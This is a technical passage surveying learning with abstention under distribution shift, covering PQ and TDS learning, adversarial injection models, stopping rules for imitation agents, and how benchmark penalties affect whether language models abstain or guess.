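The true rule never calls a normal picture explicit, so if many of the remaining test pictures are explicit, the reliable learner must find a rule that catches about as many. Once the rule it finds catches almost none, few mistakes remain. With a target of 5% for errors and abstentions, reaching this point takes at most about 120 rounds.

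The conversion also works in the other direction. Given noisy examples, we can run a PQ learner with the negative ones as training data and the positive ones, without their labels, as the test batch. We then call an input positive if the PQ learner calls it positive or abstains. The PQ learner rarely abstains on training inputs, so there are few false positives. On the test batch, the PQ learner rarely contradicts the best rule that has no false positives, so the resulting classifier misses few of the positives that this rule would catch.

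Reliable learning can be easier than finding the best fit. A *parity* rule answers "yes" when an odd number of certain yes-or-no features are present. No efficient algorithm is known for learning parities from noisy labels, and some cryptography depends on this being hard, but parities are easy to PQ-learn. The learner labels the test inputs that are combinations of training inputs, since the training labels determine theirs, and abstains on the rest.

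### Why simple rules are hard

*Conjunctions*, rules that require several features at once, are easy to learn in the ordinary way, because the learner can keep every feature that all the positive examples share. Learning to abstain well with them is much harder, because an efficient algorithm for it would solve a problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1984.

Valiant's problem concerns *DNF formulas*, which join conjunctions with "or". Suppose a picture is explicit exactly when it satisfies at least one of ten conjunctions. Then no normal picture satisfies any of them, and at least one conjunction covers a tenth of the explicit pictures. A reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore find a rule that detects about a tenth of the explicit pictures with almost no false alarms. This rule is only slightly better than guessing, but *boosting* can combine many such rules into an accurate classifier.

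*Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) notes that no one has improved on the best known algorithm for learning DNF formulas of polynomial size in over two decades. With n features, its running time is 2 to a power that grows like the cube root of n. For a million features, that is on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants in the exponent.

There is now stronger evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) connects the problem to *learning with errors*, the task of distinguishing slightly inaccurate linear equations with a common secret solution from random ones. Much of modern cryptography relies on this task being hard. If it is as hard as cryptographers commonly assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF formulas of polynomial size and, by Kalai and Kanade's result, none can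 PQ-learn conjunctions.

For halfspaces, PQ learning with an error limit of t is at least as hard as learning a rule that requires an input to be on the correct side of about 1/t halfspaces. *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) lists polynomial-time learning of such rules under arbitrary distributions as an open problem even for two halfspaces. A negative example shows that the input is on the wrong side of at least one halfspace, but not which one. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of features, n. The exponent grows roughly like the square root of n, so 10,000 features would still take at least on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

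These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every P, every Q and every rule in the family, but a particular filter on particular uploads may do much better.

### Rejecting the whole test set

A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier may only want to know whether it works on the hospital's own patients. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a model for this, abbreviated TDS. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and returns a classifier that answers every input. With high probability, it must meet two conditions:

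- *Soundness:* if it accepts, the classifier's error rate under Q is at most t.
- *Completeness:* if P and Q are the same, it accepts.

A TDS learner may reject a test set that differs only slightly from the training data. At an outside share of 1%, referring every upload would give the image filter over three times the loss of answering them all.

TDS learning can still be much harder than ordinary learning. A *monotone* rule is one where adding a feature never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Klivans and colleagues proved that, with uniformly random yes-or-no features, TDS learning of monotone rules takes time exponential in n. Ordinary learning of these rules takes time exponential in only about the square root of n.

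Any PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner if the whole test set is rejected whenever the learner abstains on too many inputs. When P and Q are the same, it rarely abstains, so the set passes. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) proves that, conversely, an efficient TDS learner for any two-class family can be turned into an efficient PQ learner, provided the TDS learner works for every P. This is surprising because a TDS learner gives one verdict on the whole test set, without identifying which inputs are strange.

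### From one verdict to a test for single inputs

If the TDS learner accepts the test set, its classifier is accurate under Q, and the filter can answer every input. If it rejects, that is evidence that the test set did not come from P, because the learner would almost certainly have accepted a batch from P.

Suppose the learner accepts 99% of batches of 1,000 ordinary inputs, drawn from P, but only 49% of batches of 1,000 test inputs, drawn from Q. If we replace the members of an ordinary batch with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. We can use that step to guess whether an unknown input came from P or Q. We fill the other 999 places from the same sources as at that step, put the unknown input in the remaining place, and run the learner. We guess P if it accepts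 the batch and Q otherwise. When both sources are equally likely, this guess is right about 50.025% of the time.

Boosting usually strengthens such a weak test by giving more weight to the inputs it gets wrong. This can fail here because the TDS learner may accept the reweighted test set. In that case, the learner provides no new weak test, only a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted test set but may not be accurate on the real one.

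Klivans and colleagues instead send each input through a grid of junctions. At each junction, they run the TDS learner on just the training and test inputs that reach it:

- If few ordinary inputs reach the junction, the filter abstains there.
- If few test inputs reach it, the filter can give any answer, because mistakes there add little to the error rate.
- If the learner accepts, the filter uses its classifier there.
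- If the learner rejects, it provides a new weak test, which sends each input left or right.

Ordinary inputs drift slightly to one side and test inputs to the other. If the learner uses m inputs, the test at each step has an advantage of about 1/m. After m² steps, the drift is about m, roughly as large as the random scatter, and a moderate multiple of m² steps separates the groups. The filter abstains on inputs that end up on the test side. The junctions where it uses a classifier receive separate sets of inputs, so if each classifier is wrong on at most a share t of the test inputs it receives, together they are wrong on at most a share t of all test inputs.

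This takes polynomial time but isn't practical. For m = 1,000, the grid has more than a million levels.

The result matters mainly because it extends the hardness of PQ learning to TDS learning. If the guarantee must hold for every P, an alarm for the whole test set is no easier to build than a selector for single inputs. This remains true for halfspaces even when no input is very close to the boundary, because conjunctions are a special case of such halfspaces.

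### Asking for labels

Letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses is one way to avoid the hardness. Klivans and colleagues proved that this makes halfspaces PQ-learnable in polynomial time for every P and Q. The learner makes all its requests before it sees any test inputs.

To learn a halfspace with weights w whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner requests labels for random points spread evenly in all directions. It reverses the sign of each point labeled negative, then averages the results. This average approximates the direction of w. If the estimate is within γ/3 of w, the learner can safely answer all inputs of length 1 that are at least 2γ/3 from the estimated boundary. These include all inputs of length 1 that are at least γ from the true boundary.

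Many ordinary inputs may be too close to the decision boundary for the learner to label reliably. The learner stretches and rescales the data until a reasonable fraction of the inputs are far enough from the boundary, learns to label those, and repeats the process on the rest. It abstains on any test input that no round can label. With high probability, all the labels it gives are correct, as Rivest and Sloan required in 1988.

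With 100 features and a 5% limit on abstentions under P, the algorithm as written requests more than a billion labels per round, though a tighter analysis might reduce this number. For the image filter, the random points would look like coloured noise, and a moderator could not sensibly label them explicit or normal. The method suits problems where a simulation or experiment can label any input.

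### When the training distribution is known

The hardness results apply when P can be any distribution. Efficient algorithms exist for several families if the designer knows that P has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian distribution or independent fair coin flips.

The first TDS algorithms compare the *moments* of the test set (averages of features and of products of features) with those of P, and reject the set if any differ too much. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that even a tiny shift can make the test set fail this comparison. They removed the suspicious inputs instead, which gave the first efficient PQ learners for halfspaces and several other families under such distributions.

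Suppose one feature of ordinary inputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% of test inputs come from a spammer who always sets it to 6. The average square of the feature is 1 for ordinary inputs and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 36 = 4.5 for test inputs. Because of this excess, the algorithm looks for a cut-off. Values beyond 4 in either direction make up about 10% of test inputs but only 0.006% of ordinary ones, so the algorithm can reject them all while losing almost no ordinary inputs. It searches for such an excess in every polynomial of the features up to a certain degree, and repeats until none remains.

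### Iterative Chow Filtering

Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) improved the filter in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* by taking the classifier's labels into account. They named it after *Chow parameters*, which are averages of a classifier's output multiplied by products of features. C. K. Chow studied these parameters in 1961.

The algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then repeats the following step, treating the inputs that the classifier labels positive and those it labels negative as separate groups:

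1. Search for a polynomial whose average over one group is small for ordinary inputs but large for the remaining test inputs.
2. Find a cut-off beyond which inputs in that group are at least R times as common in the test set as in ordinary data.
3. Reject everything in the group beyond the cut-off.

The algorithm stops when no such polynomial is left. Each rejected region's share of the test inputs is at least R times its share of the ordinary inputs. The regions' combined share of the test inputs can't exceed 100%, so together they contain at most about 1/R of the ordinary inputs.

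The filter can detect a spammer who sends only pictures that the classifier wrongly calls explicit. The proof assumes that the true rule, written as 1 for explicit and 0 for normal, lies between two polynomials that are close together on average under P. Subtracting the lower polynomial from 1 gives a polynomial that is at least 1 on normal pictures, but usually near zero on pictures drawn from P that the classifier calls explicit. If the test set contains many of the classifier's mistakes, the average of this new polynomial is therefore suspiciously large. The algorithm doesn't know this polynomial, so it searches all polynomials of the right degree.

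Goel and colleagues' algorithm requires the average *squared* gap between the two polynomials to be small. If the gap is 10 on one input in a thousand and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01 but its average square is 0.1. If only the average gap has to be small, polynomials of much lower degree suffice for some families, which makes the search faster. The table gives running times for n features when the target error and abstention rates are fixed.

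| Family of rules | Training distribution | Earlier best | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Independent fair coin flips | n to a power of about √s | n to a power of order (log s)² |
| Thresholds on quadratic polynomials | Independent fair coin flips | Exponential in n | Polynomial in n |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | Bell curves and similar shapes | None | Polynomial in n |

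The improvement for DNF formulas matters mainly for large formulas. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the two exponents both equal 256 at s = 65,536. At that size, either algorithm would take about 10⁵¹² steps with 100 features.

If the true rule is in the family, the error on the test set is guaranteed to be at most about R times the classifier's error on ordinary inputs. If that error is 0.1% and R = 20, the filter makes mistakes on at most 2% of test inputs and abstains on at most 5% of ordinary ones. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, and the classifier does no better, the limit on errors is at least 0.04R, and no value of R brings the limits on errors and abstentions both below 20%.

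### How far this is from images and text

A polynomial running time can also have a large exponent. For halfspaces with noisy labels, the exponent in Goel and colleagues' bound grows roughly as 1/t⁴, which is 10,000 when t is 0.1. Some of this growth may be unavoidable. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied a stricter form of TDS learning with noisy labels. He proved that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/t, even for halfspaces and a known bell curve. The proof covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, which include most standard methods.

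A colour photograph reduced to 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. There are about 11 billion products of two of them and about 2 × 10¹⁹ products of four, so even a low-degree search over pixels is impractical. Photographs also do not follow a bell curve or consist of independent coin flips, and the words of a text depend strongly on one another. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or of text.

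A developer could instead apply the filter to the few hundred features that a trained network computes. With polynomials of degree one, the first step of Goel and colleagues' algorithm measures how far an input lies from the ordinary average relative to the spread of the data, much as the Mahalanobis score does. The filter would then take little computation to run. The guarantee would still hold only if extreme feature values were rare and the true rule lay between two suitable polynomials of those features. A developer can check the first condition roughly on ordinary data but has no practical way to check the second.

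## Deciding one input at a time in a contaminated stream

The batch methods need many test inputs before they can answer any. A processor running a program can't wait that long. When it reaches a condition, it can guess which branch the program will take and start work early, or wait until it has evaluated the condition. A right guess saves time, a wrong one wastes work, and waiting loses only the head start. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate a model in which a learner must answer or abstain on each input as it arrives, while an adversary adds its own inputs to the stream.

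### The adversarial injection model

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced this *adversarial injection model*. Before the stream starts, the adversary picks the distribution P of ordinary inputs and a true rule from a known family of classifiers. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary either injects an input of his choice or lets nature draw one from P. He decides before seeing what nature would draw.
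2. The learner sees the input and either answers or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the input was ordinary or injected.

The total error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on ordinary ones. Abstaining on an injected input adds no error, and the adversary may inject any number of inputs. The learner can count its wrong answers, but it can't tell how many of its abstentions were on ordinary inputs.

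If half of a million uploads are spam and the filter refers all the spam to a moderator, a fixed loss of c = 0.1 per abstention adds up to 50,000, while the injection model counts no error. Yu and Blanchard (2026) point out in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that free abstention on injected inputs keeps the total from growing in proportion to the number of injections. But the injection model counts an abstention on an ordinary input as heavily as a mistake, which is ten times the fixed loss in the running example.

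The model gives no penalty for abstaining on adversarial inputs. This suits the processor, because waiting on such an input leaves it no slower than a processor that never guesses. It suits the image filter less well, since moderators also spend time on the spam it refers to them. An attacker could exhaust the moderators this way, but the model counts no damage unless the attacker also makes the filter refer ordinary pictures.

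If the learner cannot abstain, an adversary can force endless mistakes even on a simple family of rules. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels everything above some cut-off positive. The adversary keeps sending numbers between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive, where either label is still possible.

The strict policy of answering only when all surviving classifiers agree makes no mistakes here, and it rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. Among any n ordinary inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off can have a label that the others don't determine. Each of the n was equally likely to arrive last, so the chance of abstaining on the n-th is at most 2/n. The expected number of abstentions over a million ordinary inputs is therefore at most about 29. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap around the cut-off where surviving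 classifiers disagree. This argument and most of the results below rely on *exchangeability*, which means that ordinary inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order.

For richer families, the strict policy can abstain on almost everything, as it did in the earlier example where exactly one picture was explicit.

### When the learner knows P

Goel and colleagues use ρₖ(V) to measure how much the learner still has to find out. It is the chance that the current version space V contains a classifier for every possible labelling of k random ordinary inputs. For k = 1, this is the chance that a random ordinary input could still have either label. For k above the VC dimension d, it is zero.

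The algorithm of Goel and colleagues starts with k = d. For each new input, it calculates what ρₖ would become if the label were positive and if it were negative.

- If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it abstains.
- Otherwise, it gives the label that would leave ρₖ larger. If this answer is wrong, the correct label reduces ρₖ to less than 60% of its previous value.

When ρₖ falls to 1/Tᵏ, the algorithm moves down to k − 1. Once ρ₁ is at most 1/T, it switches to the strict policy.

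In the example with one explicit picture, suppose ordinary uploads are spread thinly over a huge number of pictures. If a new picture were explicit, every other label would be settled and ρ₁ would drop to zero, whereas a normal picture would barely change ρ₁. The filter therefore answers "normal" and never has to abstain. It makes one mistake if the explicit picture arrives, but doesn't repeat it if a spammer uploads the picture again, because it has now seen the label.

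The algorithm rarely abstains on ordinary inputs. It abstains only when both possible labels would leave ρₖ large, which happens only if the new input together with k random ordinary ones is often completely undetermined. Averaged over ordinary new inputs, the chance that these k+1 inputs are completely undetermined is ρₖ₊₁, which the algorithm has already reduced to at most 1/Tᵏ⁺¹. The chance of abstaining on an ordinary input is therefore at most 5/T, and the expected number of such abstentions over all levels is at most 6d.

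Mistakes are limited because each one shrinks ρₖ. Reducing ρₖ from 1 to 1/Tᵏ takes at most about 2k·log T mistakes, and summing over the levels k gives a bound of order d²·log T.

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the bound should grow with d rather than d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this in November 2026 by combining all the levels in one sum,

Θ(V) = Σ βᵏρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d,

where β is a number the designer chooses. Their learner abstains if both labels would leave Θ above three quarters of its current value, and otherwise gives the label that leaves it larger. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ, and each mistake removes at least a quarter of it. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always survives. The number of mistakes is therefore at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), and the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000,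 these limits are 480 mistakes and two abstentions.

### What not knowing P costs

A learner that doesn't know P could try to estimate ρ₁ by setting aside each past input in turn, checking whether the others determine its label, and counting how often they don't. Blanchard and colleagues show how an adversary can ruin this estimate with copies. Suppose the learner has seen 100 ordinary inputs, and for 10 of them the others don't determine the label. If the adversary injects 900 copies of one of the remaining 90, the estimate falls from 10% to 1%, although the copies add no information.

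In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (February 2026) proved that no method can fully make up for not knowing P. In their construction, the inputs are points on a branching tree, and each classifier in the family labels the points along one downward path positive and all others negative. The VC dimension is only 1, because no classifier can label two points on different branches positive, or label a point positive and a point above it on the same path negative.

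For a stream of a million inputs, the adversary proceeds as follows:

1. He picks a random hidden path down a tree in which every point has 1,000 children. This path is the true rule.
2. He divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. The inputs in each block are random draws from the children of one point on the hidden path, and each new block moves one step down. Exactly one of the 1,000 children is on the path, so exactly one is positive.
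3. He picks one block at random and makes its distribution P. The inputs in that block are ordinary, and he injects all the others.

When the learner sees a new input in a block whose positive child has not yet appeared, it can abstain or answer. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is the ordinary block and the abstention counts as an error. If it answers, the chance of a mistake is at least 1 in 1,000, except in the rare case where only one child is left. Either choice adds about 0.001 to the expected error. Finding the positive child helps only for the rest of that block. Edelman and Goel's calculation gives a total expected error of at least about 200, and in general the error grows at least in proportion to √T.

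The OOD probability r(x) is impossible to learn from this stream. It is 0 for inputs in the ordinary block and 1 for all others, but the inputs and labels follow the same pattern whichever block is ordinary. Even a learner given the whole construction, including the outside share of 99.9%, could do no better than estimate r(x) = 0.999 for every input. The density-ratio methods described earlier compare the stream with a sample known to come from P, and this learner has no such sample. If it were given P, it could answer "negative" in the ordinary block and abstain without penalty on the other 999, making at most one mistake.

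This is a worst case in which almost the whole stream is adversarial, so it does not show that a stream with 1% spam is equally hard.

A filter with a clean training set also has an advantage over Edelman and Goel's learner, though it still doesn't know P exactly. The algorithms for known P use probabilities as small as 1/Tᵈ, and Edelman and Goel note that estimating these in the obvious way could take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. Yu and Blanchard found a method that needs fewer samples when the adversary chooses his injections in advance. To abstain on about one in s ordinary inputs, their learner needs roughly s·d² clean inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, and makes on the order of d²·log s mistakes. But the constants are very large. As printed, the theorem requires more than 600 million clean inputs to guarantee a 1% abstention rate over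 a million rounds, even when d is 1.

### Learning from the contaminated history

Goel and colleagues had already found algorithms for learners with no clean sample. Their error is roughly √T for families of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Edelman and Goel added an algorithm for straight-line boundaries in the plane, with error of roughly T^(2/3).

Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every family of finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, *AbstainBoost*, runs a separate learner for every possible guess about which past inputs were ordinary. One of these guesses is correct, so its learner uses only clean data. AbstainBoost combines the learners' answers by voting and removes those that have made too many mistakes. For any α from 0 to 1/3, it makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²·T^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs, ignoring logarithms. Setting α to 1/4 makes both grow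 as T^(3/4). They also proved that, for some family of VC dimension 1, every learner must make at least on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs.

Blanchard and colleagues closed most of this gap without guessing which inputs were ordinary. Their learner looks for sets of past inputs whose labels could all have been different, given only the labels outside the set. It gives each set of k inputs a weight of βᵏ and adds up the weights. It does not divide by the number of past inputs, so the adversary can't dilute the total with copies. As before, the learner abstains if the total would stay above three quarters of its current value whichever label is correct.

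Each new input multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, while each mistake removes at least a quarter of it, so the number of mistakes is at most proportional to βT. In any history, the learner would abstain on only about 2d/β of the inputs if each arrived last, so by exchangeability the i-th ordinary input has a chance of at most about 2d/(βi) of causing an abstention. Giving older inputs more weight removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on abstentions. The result is on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. No learner can improve on this trade-off for every family by more than a constant factor.

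### Adversaries who react

This last guarantee applies to an *oblivious* adversary, who chooses all injections before the stream starts. An *adaptive* adversary can react to the learner's answers and to earlier ordinary inputs, like a spammer who watches which pictures get through. The guarantees for known P hold against both.

The exchangeability argument for the contaminated history requires shuffling the ordinary inputs while the injected ones stay fixed. If the adversary chooses injections in response to ordinary inputs, shuffling those inputs would change the injections too. Blanchard and colleagues therefore need an extra condition, finite *reduction dimension*, which limits how many different version spaces a small number of labels can produce. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition.

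For linear classifiers with p features, the bound on mistakes against an adaptive adversary is of order T^α + p⁵·log⁵T. With a million inputs, log⁵T is about 500,000, so the second term is about half the length of the stream with one feature and exceeds it with two. Yu and Blanchard asked whether every family of finite VC dimension allows error that grows more slowly than T against adaptive adversaries, and the newer result does not settle this.

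### Brackets and arbitrary labels

*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, November 2026) drops the assumption that one classifier in the family labels everything correctly. The adversary may choose any labels, and the method also works against adaptive adversaries. The learner uses *brackets* instead of trying to identify the true rule.

A bracket for a classifier h is a pair of rules. The cautious rule labels a picture "explicit" only when h does, and the broad rule labels it "explicit" whenever h does. For example, if h labels a picture explicit when some score exceeds 0.5, the two rules could use cut-offs of 0.52 and 0.48. When both rules give the same label, h gives it too, so a learner that answers only when they agree never makes a mistake that h would not make.

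At the start of each block of inputs, the learner builds a collection of brackets in which:

- every classifier in the family has a bracket
- the two rules in each bracket agree on every past input

It then chooses a bracket at random for each new input and reduces the weight of brackets that have given wrong answers. It doesn't require knowing which past inputs were ordinary. The two rules agree on all past inputs, including the ordinary ones, so standard learning theory implies that they will rarely disagree on future ordinary inputs. Injections add points on which the rules must agree, so they can't weaken this conclusion.

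For suitable families, including linear classifiers and neural networks built from threshold units, Montasser's method abstains on at most roughly T^(2/3) ordinary inputs and makes at most roughly T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best single classifier in the family. If one classifier fits every label, both bounds can drop to about √T. The method does not cover every family of finite VC dimension, because some with a VC dimension of only 2 need far too many brackets.

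Montasser's guarantee can be weak because it compares the filter with the best single classifier, which has to answer every input, including the injected ones. If 10% of a million uploads are injected, and that classifier gets all of them wrong along with 2% of the ordinary uploads, it makes 118,000 mistakes. The guarantee would allow the filter to make more than that, even though it could have abstained on every injected upload without penalty.

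### What the rates mean for a million inputs

The table gives the size of each bound for T = 1,000,000 and d = 10, omitting constants. For unknown P, it also omits logarithms and, in the last row, factors that depend on the family.

| Setting | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Known P, Goel and colleagues | d²·log T ≈ 1,400 | d = 10 |
| Known P, Blanchard and colleagues | d·log T ≈ 140 | 2 |
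| Unknown P, Yu and Blanchard | T^(3/4) ≈ 32,000 | d²·T^(3/4), more than a million |
| Unknown P, Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) ≈ 3,200 | √(dT) ≈ 3,200 |
| Unknown P and arbitrary labels, Montasser | T^(2/3) = 10,000 above the best classifier | T^(2/3) = 10,000 |

The missing factors can be large. Including the constant raises the limit of 3,200 mistakes to about 21,500, or 2% of the stream. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, the main factor that depends on the family raises Montasser's 10,000 excess mistakes to about 55,000. These are worst-case upper limits, so the algorithms may do much better on a real stream.

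An owner can also accept more abstentions to get fewer mistakes, or the reverse. For unknown P and d = 10, the best bound allows any combination where the number of mistakes times the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is about 10 million, again ignoring constants. If an abstention counts as a tenth of a mistake, the loss is lowest at 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, for a total of 2,000. But if 10% of uploads are spam and moderators review all of it, those reviews add another 10,000, which the injection model leaves out of the loss.

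All of these results concern the number of errors, not computing time. Goel and colleagues left efficient algorithms for later work, and AbstainBoost is impractical to run because its list of guesses is far too long.

### When labels arrive only after a prediction

In some applications, the learner sees the correct label only if it answers. A lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this *censored feedback*.

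Censoring does not change the guarantee when P is known, because the learner needs to update its version space only after a mistake, and it always sees the label then. When P is unknown, the exchangeability argument fails if the learner runs the same algorithm on only the labels it receives. Its own decisions determine which inputs are labelled, so the labelled inputs are no longer a fair sample.

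Blanchard and colleagues instead store every input without its label, and use labels only to update the version space after mistakes. They also reset the version space to the full family at regular intervals, about every 44,000 inputs for d = 10 and a stream of a million inputs. This limits how many version spaces the proof has to consider. Against an oblivious adversary, the guarantee is the same as before up to constants, except that the abstention bound gains a term of order d·log³T. This term is negligible for very long streams, but for a million inputs it is roughly 30,000, ten times the main term.

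Montasser's method needs a smaller change. The learner abstains when the abstaining brackets hold more than a certain share of the total weight, and otherwise picks one of the brackets that give an answer. The rates stay about the same.

The image filter has nearly the opposite problem. A moderator supplies a label when the filter abstains, but a published picture gets one only if somebody complains. The guarantees above don't cover this case, because they all assume that the learner gets feedback on every mistake.

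### Agents that stop partway through a task

An agent carrying out a task makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to agents that learn by copying an expert. Its example is a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. The car should pull over instead of attempting a normal turn on ice.

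The learner receives two kinds of recording. Those from the training environment show both the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. Those from the new environment show only the situations, as public dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering commands. The learner must produce a *policy*, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. Goel and colleagues require two things:

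- *Completeness:* the agent rarely stops in the training environment.
- *Soundness:* in the new environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule.

The *SeqRejectron* algorithm adapts Rejectron, the batch method described earlier. It picks one policy that fits all the training recordings and a few rival policies, called *validators*, that also fit them. The agent follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently and then stops.

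This works for policies that don't randomise because the agent and the expert behave identically until the agent first takes an action the expert wouldn't. The agent therefore only has to stop before then. The expert's policy is unknown, but it also fits the training recordings, so the algorithm searches for validators that would catch a departure from any policy that fits. For any such policy, at most 20 validators, chosen at random in a suitable way, stop too late on no more than 5% of the new recordings on average, however long the task is and however many policies fit.

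If a task has H steps and its total cost is at most 1, the bound for applying Rejectron separately to each step requires on the order of H² times as many recordings as SeqRejectron, or roughly a million times as many for 1,000 steps. SeqRejectron can still require a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and a million recordings of each kind, its printed bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the maximum possible cost) are each at most about 14%.

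If policies can randomise, a single difference between two of them may mean little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between their action probabilities over the whole task and stops when the total grows too large.

The method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. If that environment is a blizzard, for example, someone must already have driven through one safely. The method also assigns no penalty for what happens after the agent stops. That is reasonable if the car can pull over, but not if it has to stop in the middle of a motorway.

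## Applying the rule to language models

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". Its tendency to answer or abstain usually comes from training rather than from a separate selector, and developers shape that tendency by how they score its answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

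### How grading sets the abstention cost

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability s of being right has an expected score of

s − (1 − s)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when s is greater than t.

This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. If we rescale so that a wrong answer loses 1, abstaining loses c = 1 − t.

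| Confidence needed (t) | Points deducted for a wrong answer | Abstention cost (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |

Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.

The first row is ordinary accuracy scoring, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365, therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

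Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains false statements. On most of these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Web search doesn't change this incentive, because guessing still gives a higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

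Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating t in the instructions for each question. If the penalty isn't stated, a model tuned for a small penalty will answer too often under a large one. Stating t lets the same model do well under both by abstaining more when t is higher. Testers can check whether a model does this by asking the same questions at several values of t and comparing the error rates.

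A stated penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers to some kind of question but right only 45% of the time. At t = 0.9 it will answer, and its average score will be 0.45 − 0.55 × 9 = −4.5 points per question.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. This corresponds to t = 0.5 and c = 0.5. Scores run from −100 to 100, and the best models at the time scored barely above zero. The firm removed the easiest questions in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the harder set, with a score of 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

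Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it got about 12% wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. If we count those 9% as abstentions, its loss at c = 0.5 is 0.165, far below the 0.5 for abstaining on everything. At c = 0.1, its loss would be 0.129, higher than the 0.1 for abstaining on everything. Fable might abstain more often if it were told that a wrong answer is penalized ten times as much as an abstention.

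The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both had rates of 4%. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reported 11% for Carbon at its October launch. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) presented launch results at high effort.

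These differences are large, but a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Fable has the highest overall score, yet its figures imply a rate of about 57%, close to Astra's. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Not every wrong answer is a blind guess, either. If a model is 90% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and its confidence is accurate, it should answer them all at t = 0.5. It will get about ten wrong and abstain on none, so its "hallucination rate" will be 100%.

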